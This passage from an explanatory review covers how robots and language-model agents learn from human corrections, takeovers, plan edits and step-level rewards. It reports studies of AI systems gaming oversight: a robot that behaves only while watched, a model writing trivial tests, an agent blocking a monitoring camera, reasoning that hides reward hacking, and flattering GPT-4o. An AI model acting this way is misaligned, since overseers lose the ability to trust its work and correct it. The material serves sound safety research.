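Ten people tested the method on a robot arm carrying a cup. They had to make the arm keep the cup upright, carry it closer to the table or avoid passing over a laptop. The learning arm required significantly less force and less time in contact than a conventional arm, which returned to its old path, and it did the tasks better. On a seven-point scale of how well the robot understood them, people gave the learning arm 5.1 and the conventional arm 1.7. They did not find the learning arm any more predictable.

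All ten people had technical backgrounds, and the experimenters told them which preferences to act on. In each task, the robot considered only its speed and the one feature that needed correcting, so it had to learn how much that feature mattered but not which feature the person was correcting.

That second problem is harder, because someone pushing an arm with seven joints rarely changes just one thing. A push towards the table may also tilt the cup, and the robot may infer that the person wants it tilted. Losey, Bajcsy and colleagues (2021), in *Physical Interaction as Communication*, call this unintended learning. To avoid it, they update only the feature that best matches the push. They also explain that learning weights is more useful than just storing the corrected path, because a robot that has learned to stay close to one table will also stay close to a second one further along.

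### Corrections as choices

Jeon, Milli and Dragan (2020), in *Reward-rational (implicit) choice*, give a general account in which pushes, sentences, praise and even switching a robot off are all choices that reveal something about the reward the person has in mind. To interpret a choice, a program needs information about what else the person could have chosen and what each option would have meant for the robot's behaviour.

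If she switches the robot off, for example, the alternative was to do nothing and let it complete its plan. The robot can infer that she preferred it to stop where it was. For a push, the alternatives are all the other pushes she could have made. A punishment means that she preferred the behaviour she had expected, which is close to the comparison reading of feedback in the previous section.

Jeon and colleagues assume that she usually picks the better option but sometimes makes mistakes:

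P(choice c | reward r) = exp(β r(c)) / Σ exp(β r(c′)), summing over all the options c′

In this formula, r(c) is the reward for the behaviour that option c leads to, and β measures how reliably she chooses. At β = 0 she chooses at random, and at very high values she always picks the best option. Bayes' rule then turns her choice into a probability for each possible reward function.

In the bottle example, suppose the robot thinks it equally likely that she doesn't mind the bottle or that passing it lowers her reward by 0.5. It plans the short route, and she redirects it to the long one. If she doesn't mind the bottle, the short route is worth 0.729 to her and the long one 0.590, so with β = 10 she would choose the long one only about 20% of the time. If she does mind, the short route is worth only 0.279, and she would choose the long one about 96% of the time. Her correction therefore raises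 the robot's probability that she minds from 50% to 0.96 / (0.96 + 0.20), or about 83%. With β = 1, the same correction would raise it only to about 55%.

Considering what else a person could have said also helps a program interpret instructions. A robot that stands still obeys the instruction "Do not go into the water", but someone who wanted it to stand still would have said so. Because every kind of feedback is evidence about the same reward, a program can combine them by multiplying their probabilities. In tests by Jeon and colleagues, asking for demonstrations early and comparisons later, to refine the result, worked best. They add that the kind of feedback a person chooses is also evidence, since someone who reaches for the off switch has decided that a gentle push wouldn't be enough.

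All of these inferences depend on the assumed alternatives, which the robot never observes. Jeon and colleagues acknowledge that if the list of alternatives or the model of how people choose is wrong, the robot may infer a worse reward than a designer would have written by hand. They also point out that letting users change the reward takes control away from the designer, who may need to rule out some changes in advance for a system such as a car.

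### When no available feature explains the correction

Bayes' rule spreads probability only over the reward functions that the designer supplied, so the resulting probabilities can't show that the right one is missing. Bobu, Bajcsy and colleagues demonstrate this in *Quantifying Hypothesis Space Misspecification in Learning from Human-Robot Demonstrations and Physical Corrections*, using a robot arm whose only adjustable reward feature is its distance from the table. A person twists the arm to keep a cup upright. The robot has no feature for the cup's angle, but each twist also changes the height a little, so it concludes that she cares about height. It learns a weight that doesn't reflect anything she wants, and its path begins to oscillate.

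Their remedy is to estimate β afresh for each correction. The robot compares the actual push u with the smallest push u* that would have changed the known features by the same amount:

β = k / (2λ(‖u‖² − ‖u*‖²))

Here k is the number of directions in which the person can push, and λ measures how much she dislikes effort. If she wants the cup lower and pushes straight down, u is close to u* and β is high. If most of her effort goes sideways or into a twist, she has pushed much harder than she needed to just to change the height. β is then low, which suggests that she is correcting something else.

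The program converts β into a probability p that the known features explain the push. The researchers calibrated this step with earlier corrections from people whose aims they knew. The robot then multiplies the change in its weights by p. If p were 0.1 in the mug example, the weight on height would move by 0.03 instead of 0.3.

This method learned as well as the original one when β was high, and greatly reduced unintended learning when β was low. The researchers also applied the idea to complete demonstrations. When a simulated demonstration kept the cup away from a person's body, and the robot had no feature for that, the robot's belief spread almost evenly over all the weights it was considering. A robot in this position could stop and ask what the person means, or carry on as before.

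Neither response gives her what she wanted. Ignoring the twist keeps the robot from learning something false, but the cup still tilts. More features make the problem rarer but harder to detect, because with enough features some combination will explain almost any single push. Bobu and colleagues note that the robot may then mistake a missing feature for ordinary clumsiness until it has seen many different corrections.

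A correction can also be mistaken about the facts. *Knowing When to Yield* (2026) deals with household agents that receive corrections in text. The agent's observations update its beliefs directly, but it treats a user's claim about a fact or procedure as a hypothesis until its observations confirm or contradict the claim, and it can go and check. This suits a claim such as "the mug is in the cupboard", but not a preference such as "I'd rather you kept away from the bottle". No observation of the kitchen could refute the preference, because the person is the authority on what she wants. An agent that applied the same test to both would probably check factual claims too little or dispute preferences too much.

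### Feedback on plans that nobody has carried out

All the corrections so far arrive after the robot has started doing something wrong. Reddy, Dragan and colleagues (2019), in *Learning Human Objectives by Evaluating Hypothetical Behavior*, ask for feedback on simulated behaviour instead. Their method, ReQueST, learns a model of how the world responds to actions, then uses it to generate short sequences of behaviour. The user labels each step as good, neutral or unsafe. Several neural networks learn to predict the labels, which the program converts into rewards. After enough rounds, a planner uses the predicted rewards to control the real agent.

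The program looks for four kinds of sequence:

| What the program looks for | Why it is useful |
|---|---|
| Behaviour on which the networks disagree | The user's answer is likely to change their predictions |
| Behaviour with the highest predicted reward | The user can spot bad behaviour that the networks wrongly predict is good |
| Behaviour with the lowest predicted reward | The networks see more examples of unsafe states |
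| Behaviour unlike anything labelled so far | The labels cover more of what could happen |

In one test, an agent had to reach a goal region and avoid a trap. It trained in the corner near the goal and then had to start from the opposite corner, near the trap. ReQueST learned to recognise 100% of the unsafe states without visiting any of them during reward learning, and the final agent never entered the trap. Two other methods, which used feedback only on behaviour the agent had carried out in training, learned to recognise none of the unsafe states, and their agents failed 75% of the time.

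The researchers designed this test so that agents would rarely come across the trap in training, which strongly favours a method that can generate imagined examples of it. But ReQueST also did better in a car-racing game where training and testing began in the same way. The trap task required queries showing sequences that broke the rules of the simulated world, while the best queries in the racing game showed only sequences that could really happen.

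All these experiments used programs to simulate the users. A real person would have to judge strange imagined scenes, and her labels would be only as good as the model that generated the scenes. Reddy and colleagues trained that model on random actions, which may be unsafe, though one model can be used for many tasks.

Showing a user the behaviour with the highest predicted reward could reveal a positive circuit before a robot performs it. But she labels each step separately, so she cannot label the circuit as a whole.

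### Human takeovers as penalties

In much recent robot learning, a person watches the robot practise and takes control when it is about to fail. Iavorskaia, Dietz and colleagues (2026), in *Res-HIL*, use each takeover in two ways. Their robot starts with a policy that imitates 20 human demonstrations. This policy stays fixed while a second one learns to add small corrections to its actions. When the operator takes over, the second policy learns to supply the difference between what she did and what the fixed policy would have done. The program also penalises the robot's last few actions before the takeover:

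new reward = old reward − 0.05 × 0.6ⁱ, for i = 0, 1, 2

The last action before a takeover gets a penalty of 0.05, the one before it 0.03, and the one before that 0.018. Only the first two takeovers in an attempt count, so the penalties total at most about 0.2. The reward is 10 for success and -2 for failure.

The researchers tested this on a real robot arm that inserted pegs, fitted a vent lid, and routed a cable around an obstacle before plugging it in. They compared it with imitation alone and with HIL-SERL, a leading method that uses takeovers to train the whole policy. The table gives success rates in per cent, averaged over three training runs for the methods that learned by practising.

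| Task | Imitation, 20 demonstrations | Imitation, 100 demonstrations | HIL-SERL | Res-HIL after 10 minutes | Res-HIL at the end |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Peg, easy | 36 | 84 | 100 | 100 | 100 |
| Peg, hard | 28 | 60 | 94 | 64 | 96 |
| Vent lid | 44 | 80 | 84 | 50 | 100 |
| Cable, two cameras | 46 | 80 | 0 | 66 | 88 |
| Cable, three cameras | 70 | 92 | 0 | 92 | 100 |

With HIL-SERL, the robot got the vent lid into the opening in every trial, but the researchers counted only 84% of the trials as successes. In the rest, the robot had pushed the lid straight through instead of inserting one edge first, which could damage the parts.

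The penalty in Res-HIL covers three actions, which take a little over 0.4 seconds at seven actions per second. This assumes that operators react promptly and consistently. *GAINS* (Zhang, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) tested that assumption by showing two operators 100 videos of robots failing, five times each, and asking them to mark when they would step in. More than half of the interventions differed in timing by over a third of a second from one viewing to the next, and for one operator, 13% differed by more than 3.3 seconds, so a penalty for the last 0.4 seconds would often fall on the wrong actions.

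GAINS gives a penalty of 1 for the step just before a takeover and a reward of 10 for success. Since similar actions are only sometimes followed by a takeover, it learns the range of returns each action can lead to as well as the average. It then compares several actions and picks the one whose worse outcomes have the highest average. For example, suppose one action has four equally likely returns of 8, 8, 8 and −1, and another always returns 5. The first has the higher average, 5.75, but its worse half averages only 3.5, so a cautious agent picks the second.

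In a simulated box-arranging task, GAINS succeeded 94% of the time. Zhang and colleagues report this as a 44% improvement over RLIF, which treats each takeover as a precise sign of failure. Without the cautious choice of actions, the success rate fell by 13.4% and the robot averaged 28 more safety violations during training. On two real tasks, picking up a spoon and inserting a USB plug, GAINS exceeded a 90% success rate within an hour. In the simulated tasks, people decided only when to intervene and a trained program made the corrective movements, so those results provide little evidence about clumsy corrections.

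### What a penalty for interruption rewards

A robot that loses reward whenever someone takes over can avoid the loss by doing the task well, or by doing anything else that keeps the operator from intervening, most simply standing still. In the box task, GAINS allowed up to 15 takeovers per attempt. Each takeover subtracted 1 from the reward, success added 10, and ordinary steps added nothing. A robot that expected more than ten takeovers on the way to success would do better by not moving, if the operator left a motionless robot alone. On the real robots, Zhang and colleagues subtracted 0.05 per step, so waiting lowers the reward. Iavorskaia and colleagues capped penalties and penalized failure, which has a similar effect.

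Failing where nobody is looking is harder to prevent. Suppose the operator takes over whenever she sees the robot pass the bottle, each takeover costs 0.5, and the robot otherwise continues as planned. The table compares this penalty with a cost for passing the bottle that the robot has learned from her earlier corrections:

| Route | Takeover penalty, operator watching | Takeover penalty, operator looking away | Learned cost of passing the bottle |
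|---|---|---|---|
| Past the bottle | 0.279 | 0.729 | 0.279 |
| Around the bottle | 0.590 | 0.590 | 0.590 |

With the penalty, the robot's best policy is to go around when she is watching and take the short route when she isn't, whereas with the learned cost it goes around in both cases. Jeon and colleagues' account of the off switch leads to the second kind of robot, because the robot treats the interruption as evidence that the planned behaviour was bad and receives no penalty for the interruption itself.

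A robot can exploit the operator's inattention only if it can tell when she is looking. In most of the Res-HIL tasks, the robot saw only through cameras on its gripper, which probably showed little of the operator. Even without seeing her, a robot could learn that she takes over rarely or late in certain places. Zhang and colleagues suspect that this happened to RLIF with the USB plug, where the operator's view was partly blocked. If she notices a mistake late, the penalty falls on later actions, and the robot underestimates how bad the mistake was.

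The operator's movements are a safer source of information than the penalty, since copying them gives the robot no incentive to avoid correction. They also seem to matter more. On the easy peg task, the full Res-HIL system reached 100% success in 8 minutes. It reached 92% in 30 minutes without the penalty, though it still needed frequent help, and only 20% without learning to copy the operator.

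## Hints and step-by-step feedback for planning language models

People can correct a language model in a single sentence. Depending on how the developer uses it, that sentence can affect one plan or every plan the model makes from then on.

Suppose an assistant has to arrange a flight to a meeting. It plans to find flights, book the cheapest and email the details. The user replies, "Check my calendar before you book."

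The program can add this sentence to the model's context, the text it reads before it answers. The model then writes a new plan with a calendar check before the booking. The reward and the model's weights, the numbers that training adjusts, stay the same. In the terms of a Markov decision process, the hint becomes part of the state, and the same policy acts differently in the new state. In a new conversation, the assistant may well leave out the calendar check again.

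The developer could instead use the reply for training. If a successful booking earns 1, an extra 0.5 for every calendar check would be reward shaping. Training on this bonus would change the model's weights, so the habit of checking the calendar would carry over to other tasks, including some where nobody wants it. The bonus would also be flat, so a successful plan that checks the calendar once would earn 1.5, and one that checks it three times would earn 2.5.

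### Editing a plan before the agent carries it out

Several systems let people add hints to an agent's context by working on its plan. In *Magentic-UI* (2025), a lead agent drafts a list of steps and assigns each one to another agent, which may browse the web, write code or handle files. The user can edit the steps, ask for a new draft or accept the plan. The lead agent redrafts after each round of changes and starts work only when the user accepts. If the plan has to change later, the user must approve the new one too.

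Magentic-UI can also keep a hint without any training. After a task, a language model condenses the whole record, including the user's messages, into a plan that the user can save and attach to later requests. A user who had to ask for the calendar check once could reuse the corrected plan for her next trip. She could also open and edit the saved plan, which she can't do with a model's weights.

In benchmark runs without a user, Magentic-UI matched the same team's earlier autonomous system on two sets of questions. The extra controls therefore didn't seem to weaken the agents, but those runs could not measure whether people's edits help.

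*Plan-Then-Execute* (He, Demartini and Gadiraju, 2025) tested that with 248 people. For each of six simulated everyday tasks, an assistant running on GPT-3.5-turbo wrote a plan, then turned each main step into one action. Some people could edit the plan, some could check and change each action, some could do both, and the rest could do neither. Three of the initial plans were correct and three were flawed. The table shows the percentage of final results that were correct.

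| Task | No involvement | Actions only | Plan only | Plan and actions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Currency exchange, flawed plan | 0 | 0 | 10 | 13 |
| Alarm, correct plan | 95 | 89 | 75 | 82 |
| Trip to Japan, correct plan | 6 | 23 | 3 | 22 |
| Average of all six tasks | 54 | 53 | 47 | 56 |

The currency plan put two transactions into one step, so the agent carried out only one of them. Splitting the step would have fixed this, but most of the people who could split it still ended up with the wrong result. The alarm plan needed no fixing, but some people edited it anyway, and both its quality and the success rate fell significantly. In the trip task, the agent tended to choose an itinerary that didn't match the request. People could catch this by checking the agent's actions, but editing the plan couldn't help because it was already right.

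Across all six tasks, editing slightly lowered the average quality of the plans, from 3.8 to 3.6 or 3.7 on a five-point scale. The study's design partly explains the drop, because nobody could improve a plan that already had the top rating. But the researchers excluded four people who had each produced more than three low-quality plans, which probably made editing look better than it was.

The participants had trouble telling which plans needed a hint. When asked whether a plan would lead to the correct outcome, they were right 75% to 97% of the time on the three tasks with good initial plans, depending on the task and the group, but only 3% to 27% of the time on the three with flawed plans. The flawed plans were well organised and covered most of what the task required, so their mistakes were easy to miss. Current models are far more capable than GPT-3.5-turbo, so the success rates are out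 of date. But a better planner also produces more good plans that people could make worse, and its remaining mistakes may be harder to see.

### More ways to give a hint

He, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *How to Steer Your Multi-Agent System*, tested whether better editing tools would help. Their system, AMBIPOM, draws a plan as a graph in which each node is a subtask for one agent. In the basic version, users could edit the graph by hand or comment on the whole plan for the model to rewrite. The full version also let them comment on a selected part or ask the model to merge or split steps. Thirteen people from an industrial research lab repaired four plans with each version.

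People made slightly better plans with the basic version than with the full version, contrary to what the researchers expected. Comments on part of a plan saved some rounds of conversation, but users had to select the right part and word the comment to suit it. Merging and splitting with the model's help were more popular and were associated with better plans. Users considered commenting on the whole plan easy but risky, since the model might break something else while rewriting it.

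During the sessions, people came to trust the model's help more and checked its work less. As they tired, they began to accept results that merely looked plausible. The sample is too small to say much about which tools are best, but this decline in checking is a problem for any system that relies on a person to approve plans.

Of the 178 comments that people typed, 169 told the model what to do. Only a few described what was wrong without giving an instruction, mostly when the user was trying to find a fault. The trainers in Sophie's Kitchen also wanted to give instructions but had to express them as rewards, whereas a language model can read the instructions directly.

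He, Kim and colleagues also tested how well a model follows a hint that is known to be right. They damaged 200 correct plans in various ways to produce 1,150 faulty ones, each with an instruction that described the repair. For the mathematics problems, they then ran the repaired plans to see whether the answers were correct:

| How the model revised the plan | Correct answers, all repairs | Correct answers, missing step |
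|---|---|---|
| Saw the whole plan and rewrote all of it | 84.0% | 86.0% |
| Saw and rewrote only the selected part | 54.5% | 12.8% |
| Saw the whole plan but rewrote only the selected part | 65.7% | 37.8% |
| Saw the whole plan and listed edits for a program to apply | 55.3% | 26.8% |

Rewriting only part of a plan left every other step unchanged, as intended, but the repaired plan was often wrong as a whole. When the model listed edits, a small mistake in an early edit could ruin the later ones. Rewriting the whole plan was less risky than users feared, since it preserved on average at least 97% of the steps that should have stayed the same. Partial rewriting did slightly better, 90% to 86%, when the hint changed only a step's description. The calendar hint adds a step, so the assistant would probably handle it better by rewriting the whole plan.

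### Changing the scores inside a search

A person can also guide the search that produces a plan. *VIDEE* (Lee, Ji and colleagues, 2025) describes a system that uses a version of Monte Carlo tree search to plan how to analyse a collection of texts. Each round adds two possible next steps to a branch of the tree. Three language models score each step from 1 to 5 on whether it is simple enough to carry out, whether it follows from the step before, and whether it matters for the goal. The search uses these scores as its reward and passes them back up the tree.

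VIDEE lets the user run the search one round at a time. Between rounds, she can choose which branch to extend, delete or regenerate a branch, or add a step of her own. She can also change a score and explain why, and VIDEE gives her explanation to the scoring models as an example for later steps. Changing a score alters the search's reward, so this comes close to reward shaping even though VIDEE trains nothing. A mistaken score can spoil that search, but it does not change the models' weights.

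VIDEE combines the scores along a path by taking their geometric mean. With scores rescaled to run from 0 to 1, a plan with two steps scored 0.8 gets 0.8, and it still gets 0.8 if a third step scored 0.8 is added. If the scores were summed instead, the third step would raise the total from 1.6 to 2.4. The geometric mean doesn't remove every incentive to pad a plan, because adding an unnecessary step with a perfect score to the two-step plan would raise its mean to about 0.86.

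Six graduate students tried the system. They liked being able to correct the scores but saw little need to, since the scoring models seemed consistent and the final choice was theirs. Most preferred to finish one promising plan before looking at alternatives. The two most experienced students wanted to compare plans by the results of running them, which they could not learn from the scores. The study did not measure whether people's changes improved the plans.

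### Training on scores for each step

Scoring each step has a lasting effect when the scores are used in training. A process reward model learns to predict how good each step of a solution is, often from people's labels, whereas an outcome reward model judges only the finished answer. For *Let's Verify Step by Step*, Lightman, Kosaraju and colleagues (2023) collected about 800,000 human labels marking steps in mathematical solutions as positive, negative or neutral. When they used the resulting model to select from many solutions to each problem, it selected a correct one for 78.2% of the test problems, compared with 72.4% for an outcome model.

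Those scores only selected among solutions that already existed, so the model that wrote them had no chance to exploit the scores. It does have that chance when the scores become its training reward. Suppose a process reward model scores the flight plan after each step, estimating how likely the plan so far is to succeed. The plan starts at 0.3, and the agent checks the calendar three times:

| Step | Score after the step | Reward equal to the score | Reward equal to the change |
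|---|---|---|---|
| Find flights | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.2 |
| Check the calendar | 0.8 | 0.8 | 0.3 |
| Check it again | 0.8 | 0.8 | 0 |
| Check it a third time | 0.8 | 0.8 | 0 |

If each step earns its score, the two extra checks raise the total from 1.3 to 2.9. The repeated checks form a positive circuit: without discounting, an agent could earn more by checking the calendar forever than by booking the flight. If each step earns the change in score, the total is 0.5 with or without the extra checks.

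Rewarding the change in score is potential-based shaping with γ = 1, provided the score drops to zero when the episode ends. The last move then subtracts 0.8, and every plan receives the same total shaping reward of −0.3. If the designer leaves out this subtraction, padding still earns nothing, but the agent keeps whatever it gained by reaching a state that the scoring model overrates.

In *On Designing Effective RL Reward at Training Time for LLM Reasoning*, Gao, Xu and colleagues (2024) added process rewards to a reward for correct answers, and their models learned to pad solutions by repeating correct but unnecessary steps. To prevent this, they capped the reward for each step at zero. They also used differences between the scores of neighbouring steps, so that most terms cancelled and the total stayed bounded. With both changes, process rewards improved the models' results on mathematics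 problems.

In *Rewarding Progress*, also from 2024, Setlur, Nagpal and colleagues rewarded each step by how much it changed a separate model's chance of finishing the solution correctly. This change is the step's advantage under that model. Training was five to six times as sample-efficient as with an outcome reward model. In *Stop Summation*, Cheng, Qiao and colleagues (2025) instead valued a solution by its weakest remaining step, so adding more good steps earned no extra reward. In their experiments, summing the step scores made training collapse almost at once, while using the minimum gave results comparable to training on verified answers in about 30% of the training steps.

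The developers of DeepSeek-R1, a reasoning model released in 2025, tried process rewards and gave them up. They found it hard to define a step in general reasoning and to tell whether an intermediate step was correct. They also reported that a learned scoring model leads to reward hacking, in which the model being trained exploits mistakes in its reward. Better ways of combining scores stop a model from gaining reward through length alone, but they can't correct a wrong score.

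### Approving a step without counting what follows

Ordinary reinforcement learning also credits an early step with the rewards that later steps earn. A model can therefore learn to take an early step whose only use is to make a later check easier to fool. *MONA* (Farquhar, Varma and colleagues, 2025), short for "myopic optimization with non-myopic approval", removes this credit. An overseer judges how promising each step is, considering what it is likely to lead to. The agent maximises that approval plus any immediate reward, and ignores everything that comes later. As with TAMER's short horizon, the agent relies on a person to consider later consequences.

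In one experiment with MONA, a language model wrote tests for a program, then wrote the program, and was rewarded if the program passed those tests. Suppose the program passes thorough tests 60% of the time and trivial ones every time. Ordinary training gives thorough tests an average reward of 0.6 and trivial tests a reward of 1, so the model learns to write trivial tests. Under MONA, the reward for the tests is the overseer's opinion of them, say 0.9 for thorough tests and 0.2 for trivial ones, regardless of how easily the program later passes.

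The other experiments followed the same pattern. In a loan-application task, ordinary training taught a model to use its first step to pass on information that its second step was not supposed to use. In a gridworld, an agent was supposed to push one box into a hole while a camera watched, but the ordinary learner blocked the camera so that it could push in more. MONA prevented these strategies without the overseer having to recognise them as cheating.

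MONA works because it changes which policy is best. Under the gridworld's reward, the best policy was to block the camera, and potential-based shaping would have kept it the best because such shaping is policy-invariant.

MONA's drawback is that the agent can't learn from a success that the overseer didn't foresee. If an odd first step leads to a much better plan, an agent in ordinary training can learn this from the final reward, but MONA discourages the step unless the overseer sees its value. A person or another model also has to judge every step, and the agent can still exploit a mistake in judging a single step.

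Judging a model's written reasoning also risks teaching it to mention reward hacking less without hacking less. Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026), as quoted in *Vincent Cheng's Shortform* (Cheng, 2026), describes a small training run, not part of any production model, that put direct pressure on what the model wrote while reasoning. Terms related to reward hacking became 61% rarer, but signs of hacking in the model's solutions rose by 26%, and the share of hacks it didn't mention rose from 11.2% to 36.4%. The run did not use interactive human feedback, but a person who marked down every suspicious thought she read could create the same incentive.

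### Training on users' replies

Ordinary users also give feedback that developers can turn into reward. In April 2025, OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o, then the default model in ChatGPT, trained partly with an extra reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. The new version flattered people and went along with bad ideas, and OpenAI withdrew it within days. In *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), the company concluded that this reward and other changes together weakened its main reward signal, which had been keeping flattery in check. Users had rated individual answers, and the combined reward changed which behaviour earned the most reward overall.

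A rating also discards most of what a reply contains. If the user writes "Check my calendar before you book", a thumbs-down records only that something was wrong. *OpenClaw-RL* (2026), the system that turns users' replies into short written hints, keeps more of the content. A model judges from the reply whether the agent's response was good, and the system converts that judgement into an ordinary reward. If the reply also shows what the agent should have done, the system adds the written hint to the agent's original context and compares the probability of each word in the agent's response with and without the hint. Training then shifts each word's probability in the same direction as the hint did.

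Suppose the agent had a 60% chance of booking the flight as its second step, and the hint about the calendar cuts this to 10%. The training signal for that step is ln(0.1/0.6), or about −1.8, so the agent becomes less likely to book at that point. The hint barely changes the probability of the first step, searching for flights, so training leaves that step mostly unchanged. A single low reward for the whole response would have discouraged both steps.

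This method combines the two uses of the calendar hint. The hint first changes what the model would do in context, and training then makes the change permanent. The method depends on the user being right and on the model understanding her. Training the model to check the calendar before every booking may suit an agent that works for her alone, but if the model serves many people, one person's habits are better kept in a saved plan.
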